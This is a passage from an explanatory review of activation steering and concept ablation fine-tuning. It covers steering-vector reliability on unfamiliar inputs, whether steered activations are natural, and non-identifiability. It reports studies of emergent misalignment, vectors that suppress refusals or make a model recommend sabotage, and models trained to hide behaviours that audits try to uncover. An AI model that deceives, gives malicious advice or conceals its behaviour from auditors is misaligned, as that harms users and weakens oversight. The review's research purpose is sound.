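Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the model's activations to change what training teaches. It addresses an ambiguity in the training data. A model can learn to give bad medical advice by becoming worse at medicine or by becoming malicious, and the examples fit both. The two lessons lead to different behaviour on other subjects. The method tries to block the unwanted one without changing the examples:

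1. The developer finds directions in activation space that represent the unwanted concept.
2. She fine-tunes the model as usual, but removes each activation's component along those directions whenever the model processes a training example.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to produce the example answers without using the removed component.
4. After training, she stops removing anything, and the model runs normally.

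If *v* is an unwanted direction of length 1, the removal in the second step is

*h* ← *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩*v*

In the politeness example, suppose the second number tracks length, and the developer wants a model to learn politeness without learning to write longer requests. The unwanted direction is (0, 1). Removing this direction changes the two polite activations from (4, 2) and (5, 3) to (4, 0) and (5, 0), and the blunt ones become (1, 0) and (2, 0). The later layers can still distinguish polite from blunt, but they receive no information about length, so training does not push them to rely on it.

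*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applied a closely related method to emergent misalignment, removing directions that represent characters the model learned before fine-tuning.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Same number of random directions removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
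| Persona directions removed only after fine-tuning, while the model runs | 17.7% |

Removing the directions after ordinary fine-tuning was much less effective, and the model in that test started with a misalignment rate of 27.9%. By that point, much of the misalignment apparently no longer depends on these directions. The directions also overlap with the one that represents the model's default Assistant character, so the researchers repeated the experiment without removing that direction, and the misalignment rate was still 0.0%.

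Longer training may undo the effect. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged a model from using selected autoencoder features during fine-tuning. This suppressed misalignment during one pass through the data, but it returned with further training by a route that avoided the blocked features. It returned even when the researchers froze all layers after the blocked one. In the persona experiment, however, the rate was only 0.024% after a second pass. Removing a whole set of directions might leave fewer ways for misalignment to return than penalising individual features, but the two experiments differ in too many respects to settle this.

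A low rate of misalignment is also of little use if the model fails to learn the intended task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several defences with this in mind. The best overall was to mix in safety examples to which an aligned model and a misaligned one assign very different probabilities. A developer can select these examples from the probabilities alone, without knowing anything about directions in the model's representations.

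Concept ablation depends on having the right direction, which can vary with the training data. Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions of models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model's activations, the model gave more misaligned answers. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method for finding unwanted associations automatically and reports better results than earlier methods. Without such a method, the developer has to anticipate what the model might wrongly learn from the training data, and then find where the model represents it.

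## Do steering vectors keep their effect on unfamiliar inputs?

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic tests of steering vectors on unfamiliar inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set about one trait, such as narcissism, interest in science or a desire for power. For each trait, they made a vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose settings, and tested the vector on the remaining 50%. Their two main models were Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

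### Steerability as a slope

Each question has two options, one of which shows the trait. Tan and colleagues took the model's score for that option's letter and subtracted its score for the other letter. They measured this gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. Steerability is the slope of that line. For example, if the gap is −3, −1 and 1 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 2.

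The gap is calculated from scores before the softmax, so the same slope can correspond to very different changes in behaviour. Moving the gap from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the trait option from 27% to 73%. If the gap starts at −8, the same slope and a strength of 1.5 raise it only to −5, and the model still chooses the trait option less than 1% of the time.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

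Suppose a steering vector has slopes of 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 on five questions. On the last two, it pushes the model away from the trait, and a higher strength pushes it further. A developer who looked only at the average slope, 0.6, would miss this and conclude that the vector works.

Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable. They found some for every trait, and for several traits these made up almost half of the inputs. The slopes for the most steerable traits tended to cluster around one value, while those for the least steerable more often fell into two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also reports positive average effects, even though steering moved behaviour the wrong way on many inputs.

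Part of this variation came from the answer format. A vector with a slope of 2 when the trait option was B and −1 when it was A would have an average slope of 0.5 but fail on half of the questions. Tan and colleagues found such differences for many traits, both between A and B and between "Yes" and "No". Vectors generally worked better when "Yes" was the trait answer, but which letter worked better varied by trait. The researchers had already balanced the letters and words in the examples, so balancing does not solve the problem. The format explained much of the variation for some traits, but for others most of it remained unexplained.

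Some traits hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues searched again for a better layer for the traits that responded least, but the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used. They suggest that the examples may have been poor, that the model may not represent these traits linearly, or that the model may treat what people call one trait as several behaviours.

### Changing the system and user prompts

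The researchers created unfamiliar inputs by adding an instruction about the trait, either before the user's question or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. For one trait, the belief that no humans are watching, they told the model either that it believed it was being watched or that it believed it was not.

In two of the four changes they tested, they made the vector under a neutral prompt and tested it with a user message that encouraged or discouraged the trait. In the other two, they made it under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait and tested it with a user message that did the opposite.

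Traits that were easy to steer before the change were usually easy to steer after it. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the traits by steerability, was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But it would be 1 even if every trait's steerability had halved, and steerability did fall on average, especially for Qwen. A developer could therefore use tests on familiar inputs to decide which vectors to keep, but not how strongly to apply them in a new setting. The correlation also compares averages for whole traits, so it doesn't show whether a vector will work on a particular input.

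Tan and colleagues also compared each vector with one made in the new setting. A vector's relative steerability is its slope in the new setting divided by the new vector's slope there, so slopes of 1.5 and 2 give 0.75. This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently in the two settings, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The vectors made in the two settings also pointed in less similar directions when the model's behaviour differed more. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

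The results are also relevant to the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough distance, so a vector that works on inputs close to the examples used to build it is weak evidence that a concept has the same direction everywhere. Tests in new settings are more informative, and their results here were mixed.

In 2026, *Where to Steer* repeated these prompt changes and found that some average slopes became negative. One example was the slope for narcissism on the Qwen model under a system prompt that encouraged it. The researchers then trained a method on neutral prompts to choose a layer for each input, which made the slope positive again in several such cases. Some of the failures may therefore have come from steering at the wrong layer for the input.

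### Published gains that failed to reappear

A developer who reads about a successful steering method will often want to use it on a different model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. None of the three uses the ordinary difference between two averages:

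- **DoLa** compares each token's probability at the last layer with its probability at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually through the layers.
- **Function vectors** aim to make a model do a task, such as giving antonyms, without examples in the prompt. They add up the average outputs of the attention components that matter most when the model does have examples.
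- **Task vectors** have the same aim, but replace an activation with one recorded from a prompt that contains examples.

The original DoLa study reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% on Pythia 6.9B. It did not change on five models and fell on three, including a drop from 44% to 39% on Qwen 2 72B. Part of the gain in the original study came from a calculation error. The study reported that a measure of the probability given to true answers rose from 0.41 to 0.64, but the second figure should have been 0.52.

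In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer. They suggest this explains the failures, because comparing the last layer with an early one then does little to show which answer is correct.

For the other two methods, they tested 36 models on 11 tasks and compared each result with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of that accuracy.

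| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer found | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous, because Da Silva and colleagues searched many settings and reported the best. The best layer, strength and number of attention components varied widely between models. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven larger models, but the researchers could not explain the differences between models by architecture.

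Tan and colleagues had concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because ranking the traits by steerability gave a similar order in their two models (a rank correlation of 0.769). This is compatible with Da Silva's results, since the same behaviours can be easiest to steer in two models that need different settings. Closely related models can also respond differently to the same vector. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a vector for cognitive biases controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained for reasoning.

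### No effect, the opposite effect and damaged text

On unfamiliar inputs, a steering vector can have no effect, do the opposite of what the developer wants, or produce the right behaviour but damage the text. Raising the vector's strength may help if it has no effect, but it makes an opposite effect worse and usually damages the text more.

In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths had no effect on about a quarter of prompts. Raising the strength to 8 almost always changed the model's scores, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off-topic.

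*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that detect a concept well but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted. If a vector's effect is reversed on every input, a developer can fix it by changing the vector's sign, but this doesn't help when the effect is reversed on only some inputs. In the earlier example, changing the sign of the five slopes would leave three questions moving the wrong way instead of two.

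*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas, 2025) studied 50 behaviours and found that, as steering strength rose, the trait first became more pronounced and then less pronounced. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in earlier tests, strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on a general knowledge benchmark by only a couple of percentage points, while large strengths made open-ended text worse. A slope based on two answer letters cannot detect this damage, because the model never writes a full reply.

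Even when steering seems brittle, the failure can be hard to classify. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept each method's steering strength fixed while changing the prompts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an ordinary steering vector raised the average probability of the desired answer on a hallucination test from 59% to 78%. The steered probability was 67% when they added a role to the prompt, 72% when they reframed the question, and 49% when they encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

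The Base64 result may not show that steering is brittle, as the paper claims, because 49% is about what guessing between two options would give. A small model may be unable to read the encoded question. The paper's robustness measure divides the steered result on the changed input by the steered result on the original, so it cannot distinguish cases where steering fails from cases where the model doesn't understand the input. The other changes had mixed effects. On a refusal test, adding a role raised the figure for Llama-2-13B-Chat from 75% to 86%. Of eight combinations of model and method on that test, only one met the robustness criterion, and it had already failed the criterion for control on ordinary inputs.

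### Conversations of up to 20 turns

Damage from steering can build up over a conversation, because the model reuses stored results from earlier tokens that the vector has already altered. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how often replies from Qwen3-8B were both fluent and about the desired concept over 20 turns. The share fell from 36% to 10% with an ordinary steering vector, as the model became stuck in repetition, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. The paper's own steering method did better than the system prompt by the last turn, but the test covered only five concepts and one model.

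Where the developer puts an instruction may matter as much as whether she uses steering. *DIAL* (2026) put the instruction in the first user message, and its effect had almost disappeared by the tenth turn. The paper's trained steering method, which acts on every token, still had a concept score of 0.69 at that point, down from 1.13 at the second turn. The score without steering was 0.16.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) reduced the damage by steering only the tokens that seemed to need it. They found a boundary *m* between honest and dishonest activations along one direction. In one version of their method, an activation at position ρ below the boundary moves to its mirror image, 2*m* − ρ, and activations above the boundary stay where they are. If *m* is 10, for example, an activation at 6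 moves to 14. They tested honesty over 5 turns and compassion over 10, on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Adding the same vector to every token made the text highly repetitive, while selective steering caused much less repetition and preserved the trait.

They also provide some of the best evidence that a direction can work on tasks quite different from the one used to derive it. They derived the honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a user asks an assistant about a mistake it has made. Selective steering with this direction raised scores on a separate honesty benchmark and reduced deception in Among Us, a game in which some players must conceal their role. On models trained to hide certain behaviours, it doubled the rate at which an audit discovered those behaviours. These results do not show that a fixed vector applied everywhere would have worked equally well on these tasks.

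### Agent tasks and other languages

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) made steering vectors for refusal in ordinary chat, then applied them to the same models working as agents, which act over several steps, for example by calling software tools. The vectors still worked, but at different strengths. The strength that produced half the effect was lower for agents in four of the five usable comparisons and higher in one. The increase was less certain, because it was no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for choosing the data.

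In every usable case, the vector seemed more effective for the agent at some strengths and less effective at others, a change that testing at one strength would have hidden. Another case, on OLMo-2-7B, seemed to show a reversal, but only at strengths where the model's output had already broken down. Broken output can therefore look like a reversal, so researchers need to check the text before they interpret the numbers.

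*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a more successful case, in which a vector that controls whether a model calls a tool remained effective on new tasks, interfaces and phrasings of requests. The researchers used new examples to reset the vector's strength in some tests and kept it fixed in others. This fits the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which a concept's direction stays the same but the distance needed along it depends on the context.

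Steering an agent can also have less specific effects than intended. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) made vectors for five agent traits and concluded that they amounted to a single axis of agency.

Results across languages are mixed. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) made vectors for figures of speech in one language and used them in another. The average success rate rose for 23 of 24 combinations of model and language, but the overall rate was still only 20.4%, up from 12.1% without steering. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), vectors that combined several languages helped Gemma-3 even in languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Sundanese. On Llama-3.2, they were too weak in Javanese and Sundanese. The vectors for different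 languages still pointed in similar directions, so that similarity is evidently not enough to make the model respond.

### Whether larger models are harder to steer

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect as models grew. The researchers fitted this curve, where *x* is the number of parameters in billions:

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4*e*^(−0.42*x*)

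The curve gives 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. But it has three adjustable numbers and the study had only three models, so a close fit is no evidence that the pattern would hold for other models.

A steering strength of 1 can also mean different things in different models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that the steering vector's length varied from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across Qwen3 models, with no clear relation to model size. When it compared models on the same concepts with the same measure of success, it found no significant trend in steering success with size. However, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the number of steerable concepts rose with size in the Pythia models, from 5 of 23 in the smallest to 9 in the largest, with little change between the two largest sizes.

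Larger models might still resist steering in another way. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returned to its task mid-answer while researchers were still steering it off-topic. This happened in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for smaller models. Such recovery would be useful against an attacker, but it could weaken steering that a developer adds for safety.

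### Behaviours that steer reliably

A fair objection is that the averages include many poor vectors, while a developer would use only good ones. Steering did work well for some traits in the study by Tan and colleagues, such as willingness to accept a change to a neutral goal, for which the slopes clustered around a high value. The honesty and tool-call vectors also worked well beyond the examples used to make them.

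In these studies, reliable vectors tended to have a strong effect before any change to the prompt and to move most inputs the same way. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found stronger steering for concrete categories, such as cities and people, than for abstract ones, though the honesty results show that an abstract trait can carry over too. Researchers have also proposed geometric predictors of reliability, such as how closely the activation differences between paired examples agree in direction.

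A developer can therefore improve the chances that a steering vector keeps its effect on unfamiliar inputs by calculating a slope for each test input, rejecting vectors with many negative slopes, and reading the full replies. She would still need to choose the strength again in each new setting, which requires examples from that setting.

### Kinds of novelty that remain untested

Most of these tests used instructions, languages or tasks that were absent from the data used to build the vector, but the model's training data probably included something similar. None of the studies tested a structure absent from the model's training data, such as the calendar with eight invented days. They also didn't systematically test new combinations of known concepts, such as the polite refusals in the earlier example.

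The tests also mostly changed one thing at a time. A real user might write to an agent in Javanese after a hundred turns, but nobody has measured whether the losses from each change add up or compound. The longest conversations had 20 turns, and the models had at most about 70 billion parameters. Anthropic has steered its own much more capable models during safety evaluations but did not publish how the effect varied from input to input.

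## Do steered activations correspond to any state the model reaches unaided?

Steering can give a model's later layers a novel input even when the prompt is familiar. During training, those layers only process activations that the earlier layers have computed from text. A steering vector changes an activation partway through the model, and the result may be unlike anything the later layers have processed before.

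Strong steering may damage a model's output partly because it produces activations the model would not reach unaided. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how activations can drift from their usual length or direction as steering gets stronger or its effect builds up over many tokens. The text then becomes less fluent and more repetitive. The paper's steering method limits the drift by scaling each steered activation back to its original length, but the rescaled activation could still be one that no text would produce.

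### Gaps between the activations that prompts produce

Mishra and colleagues asked whether any prompt could produce a given steered activation. They proved that, almost certainly, none could produce it exactly.

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it can receive only a finite number of prompts. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^5000 possible prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so the activations the model can reach there without steering form a finite set of points in a continuous space. A random shift from one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

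In the earlier four-sentence example, adding (3, 1) to the activation for "Close the door." gave exactly the activation for "Could you please close the door?", a coincidence of the example's round numbers. But real steering vectors come from the same model as the activations they change, so they aren't random. If a developer makes a vector from one blunt prompt and one polite one, adding it to the blunt prompt's activation at strength 1 always gives the polite prompt's activation. So counting alone doesn't show that such matches are rare for the vectors developers use.

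### Random, averaged and adversarial vectors

To deal with real vectors, Mishra and colleagues define a function of the model's weights:

*g* = (distance between the steered activation on one prompt and the ordinary activation on another)²

The two activations match only where *g* is zero. Mishra and colleagues' proof relies on a result from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), that activations are real-analytic functions of the weights if the model uses smooth functions such as GELU. A function is real-analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, the points where it is zero take up no volume. For example, *x*² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1. So if *g* is nonzero for even one set of weights, randomly drawn weights will almost surely make it nonzero too. Mishra and colleagues therefore need to find only one such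 set to complete the proof.

They do this for three kinds of steering vector:

- **Random vectors.** If the vector is zero, *g* is the squared distance between the ordinary activations of two different prompts. The earlier paper had already shown that this is not always zero.
- **Difference-of-means vectors.** These depend on the weights, but an average of real-analytic functions is also real-analytic. Mishra and colleagues construct special weights for which the match fails. They require at least two prompts in each group, which rules out the case of one blunt and one polite prompt.
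- **Adversarial vectors.** Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token. But steering adds the same vector at the next token, where a match would almost surely need a different one.

The theorems assume random starting weights, but the earlier paper showed that a finite amount of training preserves the property they rely on, so they also cover trained models.

The proof for difference-of-means vectors assumes that the prompts in a group never all have the same token at the same position. Mishra and colleagues believe that practical datasets satisfy this, but it seems too strong, because chat models usually receive every prompt with the same opening marker and formatting. The conclusion may well still hold, since a different choice of special weights could avoid the problem. The theorems also don't account for rounding, which could make two slightly different activations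 identical.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They used one vector that suppressed refusals and another that made the model act evil, with ten prompts for each.

One experiment used an algorithm to recover prompts from activations. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered every prompt from ordinary activations, and the correct tokens gave activations at a distance close to zero from the recorded ones. It failed at the first token every time on steered activations, because even the closest candidate's activation was far from the steered one.

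This is a narrow test of whether a matching prompt exists. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm compared the steered activation with just one candidate per vocabulary token. A longer prompt might produce a closer activation at a later position.

The researchers then took the closest token at each position anyway. This usually reproduced the original prompt exactly, even at high steering strengths. For instance, when asked how to get ahead at work, Llama normally gave advice such as setting clear goals, but under steering it recommended sabotage. The closest tokens spelled out the same question, and the unsteered model answered it with its normal advice.

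The other experiment allowed longer prompts. The researchers placed 1 to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before each harmful request. Such examples can lead a model to comply without steering. If they worked the same way as the refusal vector, adding more of them should have brought the model's activations closer to the steered ones. On Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as more were added, even though the model began to comply at 32 to 64 examples. On the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

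The distance may grow because the prompt gets longer, rather than because the model complies in a different way. Earlier text can shift all the activations that follow it, as Gupta and colleagues found for the days of the week, and 64 examples add a lot of text. Comparing them with equally long sets of harmless examples would help separate the two effects. In a smaller test, Llama copied a steered answer word for word from its prompt, and its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

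Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering a model into harmful behaviour isn't evidence that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. The warning is sound, but the theorems only rule out a prompt that produces the same internal state as steering. A prompt could still lead to the same behaviour through a different internal state.

### Why "natural" can only mean "near"

The theorems apply equally to a vector too weak to have any visible effect and to one that makes the model produce gibberish, so they can't explain why strong steering does more damage. A model also doesn't need activations that exactly match those from a prompt to work properly. Processing prompts in batches changes their activations slightly, and Mishra and colleagues had to allow for this in their search. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to those that prompts produce.

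The same counting argument seems to apply to manifold steering, though this is an inference, not one of their theorems. A fitted curve contains infinitely many points, and a finite number of prompts can produce only finitely many of them. Even the centroid for Wednesday is an average over several prompts, so generally no single prompt produces it. When Wurgaft and colleagues say their method stays on the activation manifold, they mean the curve they fitted. Almost every point on that curve would fail the test of exact naturalness, just like the points on a straight line.

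If both methods fail the exact test, calling manifold steering more natural can only mean that its activations stay closer to those that prompts produce. Whether that helps a developer depends on how she measures closeness.

### Nearness to what?

Straight-line distance, the simplest measure, can mislead. In the search for matching prompts, the candidate activations nearest to the steered ones usually came from the original prompt, even though that prompt produced the behaviour that steering had changed.

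Another approach is to learn which activations are common. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on a language model's activations. Researchers can then use the diffusion model to move steered activations back towards common ones. A developer could also use the language model's outputs to judge how close steered activations are to common ones, as the energy measure does for manifold steering. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that linear steering tends to push next-token predictions away from the intended distribution, and that steering along a fitted curve keeps them closer to it.

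Neither approach shows whether the later layers are working normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common ways of editing activations, including mean differences, often move them outside their natural distribution. They argue that this can be harmless. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, adding a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0 has no effect on the result, however long *v* is, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*.

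A much smaller departure can be harmful if it activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. They illustrate this with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A, B and C. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B inputs makes the network answer A, as intended, but through a unit that stays at zero for every ordinary input. The score for C increases with both this unit and a number that represents the context. When the context number is 0.5, the scores for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the network answers A because ties go to the class listed first. When the context number is 0.9, the score for C rises to 0.4 and the network answers C, which it would not do without the edit. A developer who tested only context numbers below 0.75 would not have found this error.

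*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested which measures of nearness can detect this problem. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when the researchers edited an activation. Switching the pathways off showed which edits had produced the right answer only because of them.

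Liu and Chen compared edits that worked through a planted pathway with edits that worked through the model's own computation. A useful measure of naturalness should usually rate the first kind as less natural. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest recorded activation did so only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the planted-pathway edits tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas changing it through the model's own computation often takes a larger edit.

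A test on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each unit in those layers within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test ranked the two kinds of edit correctly 82% to 100% of the time when a pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models. A refined version helped on some models and tasks, but no measure was reliable on all of them.

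These results suggest that it matters whether the later layers respond to an edited activation as they do to ordinary inputs, not just how far the activation has moved. Distance may still be informative in some settings. In a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues found that edits transferred better to new classes when they had stayed closer to the natural distribution during training.

Hidden pathways may also be rare in practice. Liu and Chen found that, in unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference edits relied heavily on units outside their usual ranges. But their test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, so it would have missed most problems of that kind.

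### Different vectors with the same tested effect

A developer can't rule out a hidden dependence on context by checking that her vector works on the inputs she has. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors at one layer can have the same effect on behaviour. For a small strength λ,

steered output ≈ original output + λ*J*(*h*)*v*

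*J*(*h*) is the matrix of rates of change from the pullback metric. If *J*(*h*)*v*₀ = 0 for some vector *v*₀, then the steering vectors *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect to first order, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which of them represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore call the steering vector non-identifiable.

Two such vectors can have different effects on a new input because *J* depends on the activation. Suppose a politeness score responds to the two numbers in the earlier example at these rates:

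| Input | Change per unit of first number | Change per unit of second number | Effect of (3, 1) | Effect of (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2 | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Refusals | 1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |

The two vectors work equally well on requests, but on refusals one makes the reply more polite and the other makes it ruder. A developer who had tested only requests would have no reason to prefer either.

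More tests narrow the choice but may still leave many options. In the Activation Flow experiments, even with 40 labelled questions, at least 3,424 independent directions in Qwen's activations had no first-order effect on the answer scores. Some of these directions may change the scores on a new question. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues report that a vector fitted to a single question generally does not transfer to others.

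Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with vectors for five traits such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular direction to each vector changed the average trait score by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. In a separate test, however, adding a perpendicular direction of the same length as the vector moved Qwen's next-token scores about as far as the original steering had. The altered vectors therefore had similar effects to the originals on the measured trait, but could have differed in side effects.

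Their experiment with new topics and genres doesn't settle whether such vectors differ in their effects on unfamiliar inputs. They report no catastrophic breakdown, but for truthfulness and agreeableness, the two versions already differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar prompts. They attribute this gap to noise in the classifiers that scored the traits, and that much noise could have hidden a real difference on the new prompts.

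A developer could use naturalness to choose between vectors that perform equally well in testing. Liu and Chen tried this on GPT-2, using a method that trains a direction to change the model's answer. On the pronoun task, when pathways planted in the model pushed units outside their usual ranges, at least 98.5% of the method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. Adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the method from using the model's genuine direction for the pronoun, 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

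## Does geometry learned on known cases carry over to new ones?

If two vectors work equally well on the inputs a developer has tested, she can't use those results to predict which will work on a new input. She might be able to predict this from the arrangement of the activations, if it follows a pattern that extends to new inputs. In the most useful pattern, changing one concept moves the activation in the same direction and by the same distance, whatever the values of the other concepts.

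She would then have to measure each change only once. Ten concepts with two values each can combine in 1,024 ways, but eleven recordings would be enough, one for a starting combination and one for each concept changed on its own. She could work out the other 1,013 activations by addition, without giving the model those inputs.

### Predicting a fourth activation from three

Suppose a developer has recorded activations for blunt and polite questions about cooking, but only for blunt questions about law.

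| Topic | Blunt | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Law | (0, 3) | not recorded |

The cooking questions give a politeness vector of (2, 0). Adding it to the blunt law question's activation gives (2, 3). If the model's own activation for a polite law question is also (2, 3), then at the positions she steers, the later layers receive the same numbers as they would from a polite law question, so it doesn't matter how complicated those layers are. But they also use activations at other positions, which may still reflect the blunt wording.

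If the polite law question is at (0.5, 5) instead, steering with the vector leaves the blunt question √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 away from it. The distance was 2.06 before steering, so the vector has moved the blunt question farther from its target. The three recordings are identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which case applies.

### Reading a variable in untrained conditions

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) tested for this pattern in the brain. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, they recorded neurons in monkeys switching between two sets of rules. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed for all four images at once, without any signal.

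The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong. But after experiencing the new rules with one or more images, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules. They had apparently inferred that the rules had changed for every image, instead of relearning each image separately.

Bernardi and colleagues asked whether the neurons represented the context, meaning the current set of rules, in a form that could support such an inference. They call a representation abstract if a linear classifier can read a variable from it in conditions that were absent from the classifier's training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts this cross-condition test with the ordinary one, in which researchers train the classifier on some trials from every condition and test it on the rest. In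 a cross-condition test, they hold back entire conditions. For example, they might train the classifier to read the context on rewarded trials only, then test it on unrewarded ones.

The difference matters because an arrangement with no pattern can pass the ordinary test. Suppose the average activity for each condition sat at a random point. With enough neurons, a classifier trained on every condition could still separate the two contexts. But a classifier trained only on rewarded trials would do no better than chance on unrewarded ones.

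The recordings from the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex passed the stricter test for several variables at once, and simulated neural networks passed it too. In the geometric description given by *Representations of common event structure in medial temporal lobe and frontoparietal cortex* (2023), the direction from low to high reward in the monkeys' hippocampus was the same whichever image they saw.

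A variable can also carry over with its direction reversed. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position in a game was on the left or the right of the screen. When they used it to read the positions of the prey, it scored 0.73 on prey the person had chosen and 0.32 on prey the person had not, where guessing would give 0.5. A score that far below chance means the neurons must have represented left and right the other way round for the unchosen prey. If a language model arranged a concept like this, a steering vector would push some inputs the wrong way, which Tan and colleagues found for every trait they tested.

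### Passing the test and landing on the target

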